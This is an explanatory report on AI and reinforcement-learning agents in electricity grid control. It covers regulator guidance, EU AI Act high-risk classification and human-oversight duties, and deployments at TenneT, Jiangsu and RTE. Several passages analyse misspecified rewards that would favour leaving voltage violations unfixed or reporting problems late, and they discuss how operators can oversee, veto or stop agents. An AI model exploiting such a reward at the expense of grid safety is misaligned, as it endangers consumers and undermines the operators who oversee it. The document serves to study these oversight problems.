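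Texas RE, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, rates AI as a moderate risk to reliability in its region. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for Texas RE, Dziho (2026) described AI as a tool that does not replace engineers or operators, and advised that people review its recommendations. In the sequence Dziho presented, an operator reviews a model's prediction before anyone makes a decision. Dziho also wanted companies to fit AI into NERC's existing reliability and cybersecurity rules.

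One of Dziho's own examples shows how little that review may catch. A model trained to recognise buses at risk of voltage problems classified 84% of its test cases correctly. It raised two false alarms and missed five of the 21 buses at risk. An operator who checked every warning would have found the false alarms, but would not have found the missed buses without another source of information. Dziho presented the model as an educational proof of concept, built on a single snapshot of a grid with artificial voltage thresholds.

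*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, similarly presents machine learning in real-time operations as decision support that gives operators information and recommendations.

CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group on the subject in 2022 under Antoine Marot, one of the organisers of RTE's competitions. In late 2022 and early 2023 the group surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, though the field has changed quickly since then. The group also selected five uses of AI to study, including congestion management. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* warns that less human oversight can leave people understanding less about how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. This concern comes from financial markets, where AI is already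 widespread.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from other countries published non-binding joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to keep people involved in decisions that affect safety and to ensure that equipment can switch to another means of control if the AI fails.

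### When a grid agent is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) lists three conditions for an AI system used in electricity supply to be high-risk, based on the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. The provider must intend the system as a safety component, the system's purpose must concern the management and operation of electricity supply, and the company using it must be a "critical entity" that its government has designated under a separate directive. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

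Most of the uncertainty is about the first condition. A safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a danger, limiting harm or supervising another safety system. Software that only improves efficiency or cuts costs does not qualify.

The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are hard to reconcile. An anomaly-detection system is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check. A program that predicts an outage and warns the control room is not high-risk, partly because the grid can run safely without it. But the Commission treats a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component, comparing it to an emergency button, even though the bridges can operate without it.

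Cuatrecasas, another law firm, explains that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The closest comparison for a grid agent is road traffic, where software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk but a platform that analyses traffic without triggering any changes is not. The table applies this reasoning to grid software at a designated company.

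| Software | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Not high-risk | One of the Commission's own examples |
| Outage warning for the operator | Not high-risk | One of the Commission's own examples |
| Adviser that looks for cheaper redispatch | Probably not high-risk | It optimises cost |
| Adviser that recommends how to clear overloads | Unclear | It supports decisions about load distribution, but the operator acts |
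| Agent that switches lines to clear overloads | Probably high-risk | It prevents damage to equipment by acting directly |
| Agent that sheds load after a fault | Probably high-risk | It limits the harm from a fault |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority, so the guidelines would not bind a court.

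The reward could become evidence in such a dispute. Under the Act, the intended purpose depends on what the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. A company would struggle to present an agent as a pure cost optimiser if the documentation showed that the agent had been trained with a penalty for overloads. For a high-risk system, the documentation must describe what the system is designed to optimise for and how much the different parameters matter, which for a reinforcement learning agent amounts to its reward and the weights in it. The Act does not require the reward to be right, but an inspector who read the documentation could see if the reward omitted, for instance, N-1 security.

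### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

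Understanding a grid agent's limitations should include knowing what its reward left out. An operator who knows only that an agent survived 98% of its test episodes may assume that someone has already checked its proposals for N-1 security. If the operator also knows that the reward was based on present line loadings, they can make that check themselves. The output can be even harder to interpret when an agent combines several topology actions, as the winner of the 2020 competition did.

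Some actions cannot be fully reversed. An operator can reconnect a town after an agent has cut it off, but the town has still lost power. Even a topology action may take time to undo, since operators have to switch equipment in a safe order.

The stop function raises a problem particular to grids, because power keeps flowing through whatever topology the agent leaves behind, whereas a stopped industrial robot's arm stays where it is. If the operator halts the agent after the second of four planned actions, the grid may be less secure than before the first. A stop also has to cover the policy and any handwritten rules together, because an agent can come to depend on such a rule, as van der Sar and colleagues' agents did. A safe stop would therefore need a prepared way back to a known topology, with a separate security check for each step.

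Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it does not require a person to approve every action. A load-shedding agent that acts within a tenth of a second could therefore comply in principle. The Act does not apply to ordinary relays, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

### The dates that apply now

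The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

The rules for listed uses such as electricity supply now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Article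 14 therefore does not yet apply to any grid agent, and there is no harmonised standard for how such an agent should stop safely.

Systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, as McCann FitzGerald explains. However, those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether a state-owned transmission system operator counts as a public authority.

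This exemption could discourage companies from correcting a bad reward. Suppose a transmission system operator puts an agent into service in November 2027 and finds a year later that its reward gives too little weight to voltage. Replacing the reward and retraining the agent would probably be a significant design change, which would bring the agent under the Act, while leaving the fault in place would keep it exempt. The operator would still have to meet the operating rules, so it could correct the fault with a check outside the agent's policy, but that may also count as a design change.

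### Matching the arrangement to the time available

The time available for a grid decision determines what a person can do, but neither the NERC standards nor the AI Act classifies decisions by how quickly someone has to make them. The 2021 competition's warning times, a minimum of ten minutes and an ideal of 35, provide a rough basis for the boundaries in this table. They have not been tested on operators.

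| Time available | Examples | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| More than about 30 minutes | Day-ahead topology, preventive redispatch | Approval beforehand |
| About 1 to 30 minutes | Clearing an overload that the line can carry for 20 minutes | A prepared action that goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it |
| Less than about a minute | Clearing a fault, holding frequency, shedding load to save voltage | Design review, with a way to disconnect the agent |

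Approval works best when the operator can compare several plans, as with El Manyari and colleagues' day-ahead planner. The operator then has time to run a full N-1 check and ask why the agent prefers one plan. Approval becomes a formality if proposals arrive too quickly to study. Baidu's agent took 20 actions in four hours after one attack. Studying each for five minutes would have occupied an operator for 100 minutes in the middle of an emergency. Approving a whole sequence at once would take less time, but the agent would need to ask again if the grid departed from its forecast.

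A veto suits cases where the operator can recognise a bad action but may be too busy to approve every good one. Suppose a line fails at 18:00 and neighbouring lines can carry the extra power for 20 minutes. At 18:02 the agent announces a redispatch that would clear the overload, and it sends the order at 18:08 unless the operator objects. That leaves the plants 12 minutes to respond. In North America, the order may bind the plants only if an operator issues it or a contract already allows automatic orders.

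The designer also has to decide what the agent should do if the operator doesn't respond. An unnecessary redispatch wastes some money, while a missed one could lead to the loss of another line, so it makes sense for the agent to redispatch without an answer. Load shedding harms consumers immediately, so if there are still several minutes left, the agent should wait for approval until the last moment at which shedding would still work.

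When the grid needs a response within seconds, the operator can oversee the agent only before and after the event. Even the 84 seconds of the collapse in Spain were too short for an operator to study a proposal from the agent. Design reviewers therefore need to set in advance the conditions under which the agent may act and the limits on its actions. Operators need to see whether it is active, as TOP-001-6 already requires for remedial action schemes, and to be able to disconnect it when they doubt its measurements. Conventional relays must remain ready to take over, or disconnecting the agent would leave the grid without protection.

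The same problem can fall in different rows of the table, depending on when the agent reports it. If the agent reports in the afternoon that three lines are insecure at a loading of 0.7, an operator has hours to approve a preventive redispatch. Under RL2Grid's idle rule, the agent would report the problem only after a line had failed, when the operator may have time only to veto an action, or not even that. More decisions would stay in the row where a person can make them if the reward counted N-1 security at every step and the agent were allowed to report problems before any line was near its limit.

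## What operators have put in their control rooms

Transmission system operators in the Netherlands, China and France have installed software that chooses control actions. TenneT, the Dutch operator, has a tool that proposes topology plans the evening before the day they cover. A controller in Jiangsu, China, calculated voltage settings every five minutes, and the zone controllers of RTE, the French operator, act within seconds.

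Only the Jiangsu controller is a policy trained on a reward. The other two are optimisation programs, which calculate each action from objectives and limits that engineers wrote. TenneT's tool also uses forecasts of generation and consumption, but these only predict conditions.

| Tool | Kind of program | Pace | Who carries out an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions, TenneT | Optimisation | One plan per day | The operator |
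| Voltage controller, Jiangsu | Learned policy | Every 5 minutes | The published account does not say |
| NAZA, RTE | Optimisation | Every 5 seconds in an early plan | The controller |

### Topology plans at TenneT

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of TenneT's tool, which covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110,000-volt grid where cheap land has attracted many solar parks. Congestion in the Netherlands has forced TenneT to refuse new connections, postpone maintenance and spend more on redispatch.

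The program calculates the flows for every permitted topology at every time step of the next day, with everything in service and after each outage on its list, which includes busbar failures. It uses the direct-current approximation for speed. It keeps topologies that stay within the flow limits and favours those that can remain in place for a long time. It then searches for the sequence of topologies through the day with the lowest weighted sum of all five TenneT objectives, from which El Manyari and colleagues took two. Two of the five measure line flows, and the other three measure how complicated a plan is to carry out.

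A weighted sum could cause the same problem here as in a reward, but the program uses many randomly drawn sets of weights rather than one. It keeps several of the best plans for each set, then selects 20 to 30 that differ in the substations they use. The operator compares these plans.

Keeping several plans per set of weights matters because some useful plans are not the best under any weights. Suppose a day has one congested hour, and the worst loading after an outage is 1.05 with no switching, 0.99 with one change and 0.90 with two. An operator may well prefer the single change, which clears the overload. If the program minimises the loading plus a penalty $w$ for each change, one change beats none only when $w$ is below 0.06, and beats two only when $w$ is above 0.09. No value of $w$ satisfies both conditions, so a program that kept only the plan with the lowest total would never propose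 the single change.

The program treats some limits as hard constraints and rejects any topology that splits more than three substations, leaves a busbar in a split substation with fewer than two connections, or would break the grid into islands after a single outage. Flow limits are also hard constraints when the program builds its plans, but it can still display plans that exceed them. A full power-flow calculation on the new day's forecast can reveal overloads in a plan that looked secure before, and the dashboard marks them in yellow or red. One plan in the paper's example still has an overload in one time step.

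In the first deployment at TenneT, the tool tests a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast. Generating new plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans each evening before they could trust them. The developers update the list less often, for example once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. This gives up some of the possible improvement, but the operators already understand the plans they are using.

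Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%, and that the tool's plans are significantly better than the ones operators often consider. They left a detailed analysis over many congested days to a later article, so the size of the typical benefit is still uncertain. The tool's objectives do not include voltage, stability or redispatch cost, which the paper lists as possible extensions. Operators still have to check voltage in their own security analysis.

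The operator chooses a plan and arranges the switching, partly by telephone. The tool sends no commands to the grid, so it needs no emergency stop and the operator can ignore it.

### Eight operators and a cooperative program

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of all eight senior operators who use GridOptions. The European research project AI4REALNET funded the study, and the sessions took place in TenneT's control room with one operator at a time. Each operator filled in a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks. The researchers marked each task as a failure, a success with help or a success without help.

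No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100.

Three of the eight then used the tool freely on a few broader tasks while the researchers recorded them. All three followed nearly the same steps. They looked at the default topology, found the congested hours, compared the alternative plans, inspected the flows in detail and opened the drawing of the switches. They sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew which switching a plan required, and the fixed shortlist probably made that easier.

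| Measure, out of 100 | Operators | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69.2 |
| Ease of use | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |

The scores for ease of use and workload are weak evidence. The researchers chose two of the three operators for doing very well in the first round, and did not compare the three with operators working without the tool. A workload of zero also suggests the tasks were too easy to reveal any strain. The more reliable result is that all eight operators could use the tool, even though they had little experience with AI and were neutral about relying on it.

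Viebahn and colleagues point out that none of the test situations included a poor recommendation from the tool. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether operators would notice one, which is the main thing their approval is meant to ensure. A follow-up could include a plan with a hidden weakness among the good ones, such as one that clears every overload but leaves voltage too high, and count how many operators reject it.

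AI4REALNET has prepared broader tests. CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, lists an evaluation framework with 62 indicators, 12 scenarios, and protocols for measuring workload and trust. Other programs simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test whether the AI can handle them. These are designs for experiments, and the GridOptions study remains the clearest published result with working operators.

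### The learned controller in Jiangsu

The team that developed the voltage-control agent Grid Mind installed a later controller in the control centre of Jiangsu's power company in November 2019. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports a test on Zhangjiagang's city grid, which has 45 substations and about 100 lines. Every five minutes, the agent read the state of the grid and calculated voltage settings for 12 generators at five power plants, in less than 20 milliseconds. The goal was to cut line losses by at least 0.5% while keeping voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 per unit and flows within line ratings.

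Its reward differs from Grid Mind's earlier one. If $\Delta$ is the relative change in losses, the formula is

$$R=\begin{cases}-O/10-V/100 & \text{if any voltage or flow breaks its limit}\\ 50-1000\,\Delta & \text{if no limit is broken and losses fall}\\ -100 & \text{if no limit is broken and losses rise by 2\% or more}\\ -1-50\,\Delta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$O$ is the sum of the squared line overloads. $V$ is the sum, over all buses outside the voltage band, of the product of the bus voltage's distances from the two limits.

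The penalty for a voltage violation is almost zero when voltages are in per unit, as the limits are. A bus at 1.10 is 0.03 above the upper limit and 0.13 above the lower one, which gives a penalty of 0.00004. If the agent clears that violation but raises losses by 1%, it receives −1.5, and if losses rise by 2%, it receives −100. The agent therefore gets a higher reward for leaving the voltage too high than for fixing it and raising losses. This conflict is most likely when voltage is too high, because lowering it usually raises losses.

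The reported results show little sign of this fault. Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid, covering about 60% of the five-minute intervals in that period. The agent cleared the voltage violations in 1,014 of the 1,019 snapshots that had them and reduced those in the other five. Losses fell by 3.6% on average, so clearing a violation and cutting losses usually went together. The formula rewards that combination generously, giving 86 points for a 3.6% cut with no violations.

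Diao and colleagues also report valid controls in 99.41% of cases. That leaves about 43 snapshots without one, but only five had unsolved voltage violations, and they do not explain the rest. They retrained the agent twice a week on recent data. Their separate test set is not fully independent of the training data, because they appear to have duplicated the snapshots before shuffling them and splitting off the test cases. Many test cases would then have had an identical copy in the training data.

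It is unclear whether the power plants ever followed the agent's settings. The paper states that the agent adjusted these settings every five minutes, but its conclusion describes the tests as numerical simulations in a real-time environment. It also mentions a separate pilot, then under way, to let agents switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone in a closed loop, with commands going directly to the equipment. There would have been less reason to present the pilot as a next step if the main controller already worked that way. The loss reductions were therefore probably calculated rather than measured. A search for results from the pilot found none.

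The voltage and line limits appear only in the reward, and the paper describes no shield. The settings could vary from 0.9 to 1.1 per unit, a range wider than the permitted voltage band. The paper does not say who approved an action or how an operator could disconnect the agent, although it lists coordination with human operators among the team's difficulties.

### Automatic curtailment in France

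RTE's zone controllers act without an operator's approval. CRE's *Report on the performance of system operators* (2023), from the French energy regulator, explains that RTE accepts occasional curtailment of wind and solar plants to avoid building lines that would rarely be full. When strong wind produces more power than the local grid can carry, a controller called NAZA, from the French for "new adaptive zone automaton", reduces the plants' output. RTE estimates that sizing the grid this way saves nearly €7 billion over fifteen years.

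According to *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, a presentation from RTE (Parisot, 2025), NAZA uses model predictive control. This kind of controller uses a model of the grid to calculate a short series of orders, sends the first, measures the result and recalculates. Each NAZA controller covers about ten substations and follows set-points from a central layer that looks further ahead and takes preventive action. Protective equipment in the substations reacts in milliseconds and remains the last resort.

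An earlier RTE plan, *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, divides the work between a local controller and a scheduler above it. The plan covers three small zones, each with a battery of 12 megawatts and 24 megawatt-hours. The local controller would send orders to the battery and the power plants every five seconds, using both the permanent and the emergency ratings of the lines. It would have no forecast, so the scheduler would handle N-1 analysis and preventive actions such as emptying the battery before a windy afternoon.

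Suppose a line carries 8 megawatts more than its permanent rating, and 80% of any change in output at a nearby wind farm flows through it. If the battery is next to the wind farm, charging it at 10 megawatts brings the line back to its rating without curtailment. An empty battery can do this for 2.4 hours, but a half-full one can do it for only 1.2 hours, after which the controller must curtail the wind farm by 10 megawatts. A controller that reacts only to the present flow cannot prepare for this, no matter how good its objective is.

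NAZA curtails plants without an operator approving each action. People set the limits and the central layer's objectives beforehand, and RTE has given NAZA an interface in the control room. If RTE counts on curtailment within seconds after a line fails, it can allow higher flows before the failure. Switching off the controller, unlike ignoring GridOptions, may then mean that those flows are no longer N-1 secure, so operators would have to curtail plants in advance or have another curative action ready.

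In its plan for developing the French grid, RTE (2025) says the controllers are still being rolled out and that it compensates producers for the value they lose. It expects the redispatch used to manage flows to grow from about 2 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 8 in 2035, and its annual cost to rise from €150 million to around €500 million. France has few fossil-fuel plants to redispatch, so RTE will need more redispatch from wind and solar plants. An agent whose reward left out the cost of these actions would therefore become more expensive to use.

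### Where the industry stands in 2026

None of the tools described here is a documented case of a reinforcement learning agent acting on a live transmission grid without an operator's approval. The Jiangsu pilot would come closest if it went ahead as planned.

*Power Grid Topology Control*, a review from June 2026, calls GridOptions the first decision-support tool for topology actions in real control rooms. In one project, NESO, the British system operator, counted 13 transmission system operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with topology optimisation tools that were partly developed and operational. It also found that tools were still confined to test environments or limited control-room support, and that only a handful of operators had begun to introduce machine learning. The most mature method was a linear model of active power, which can relieve overloaded lines but leaves out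 voltage.

Operators' concerns help explain the slow adoption. Shi and colleagues report that system operators wanted to know whether a learned voltage controller could cope with errors in the grid model, whether its actions would still be valid after a line outage, how it would perform in unfamiliar situations, and whether it would avoid unnecessary adjustments. The agents did well on these points in simulation, but the researchers still described practical deployment as "nascent".

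Artelys's winning agent in the 2023 competition included a policy trained by reinforcement learning, while GridOptions, which Artelys staff helped TenneT build, relies on optimisation. Artelys thinks an interface that helps operators make decisions is probably the most crucial missing piece for using agents like its competition winner in practice. When the organisers replaced the simulator with a more realistic one, the agent's score fell from 66.2 to 61.7, then rose to 63.3 after retraining. The loss is modest, but both grids were simulated, so it gives only a rough idea of what would happen on a real one.

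Newer projects still plan to keep the operator in charge. The German project behind *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* uses reinforcement learning and other methods to select topologies, and eventually aims to build a system that recommends actions in a control room. In February 2026, AI4REALNET (2026), whose partners include RTE and TenneT, proposed developing its assistant as open-source software and testing it with people in the loop. The assistant, called AINETUS, includes reinforcement learning agents, fast power-flow solvers and modules that estimate uncertainty, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts AINETUS, says it advises operators on topology and redispatch. ERCOT's white paper also supports keeping the operator in charge.

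GridOptions shows operators the loading after an outage beside the number of switching times, so they can see the trade-offs between plans. A learned assistant that showed only its preferred action would hide those trade-offs. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), which applies AI4REALNET's ideas to GridOptions, envisages connecting the tool to other control-room software and extending it from planning towards real time. Operators would then have less time to compare plans.
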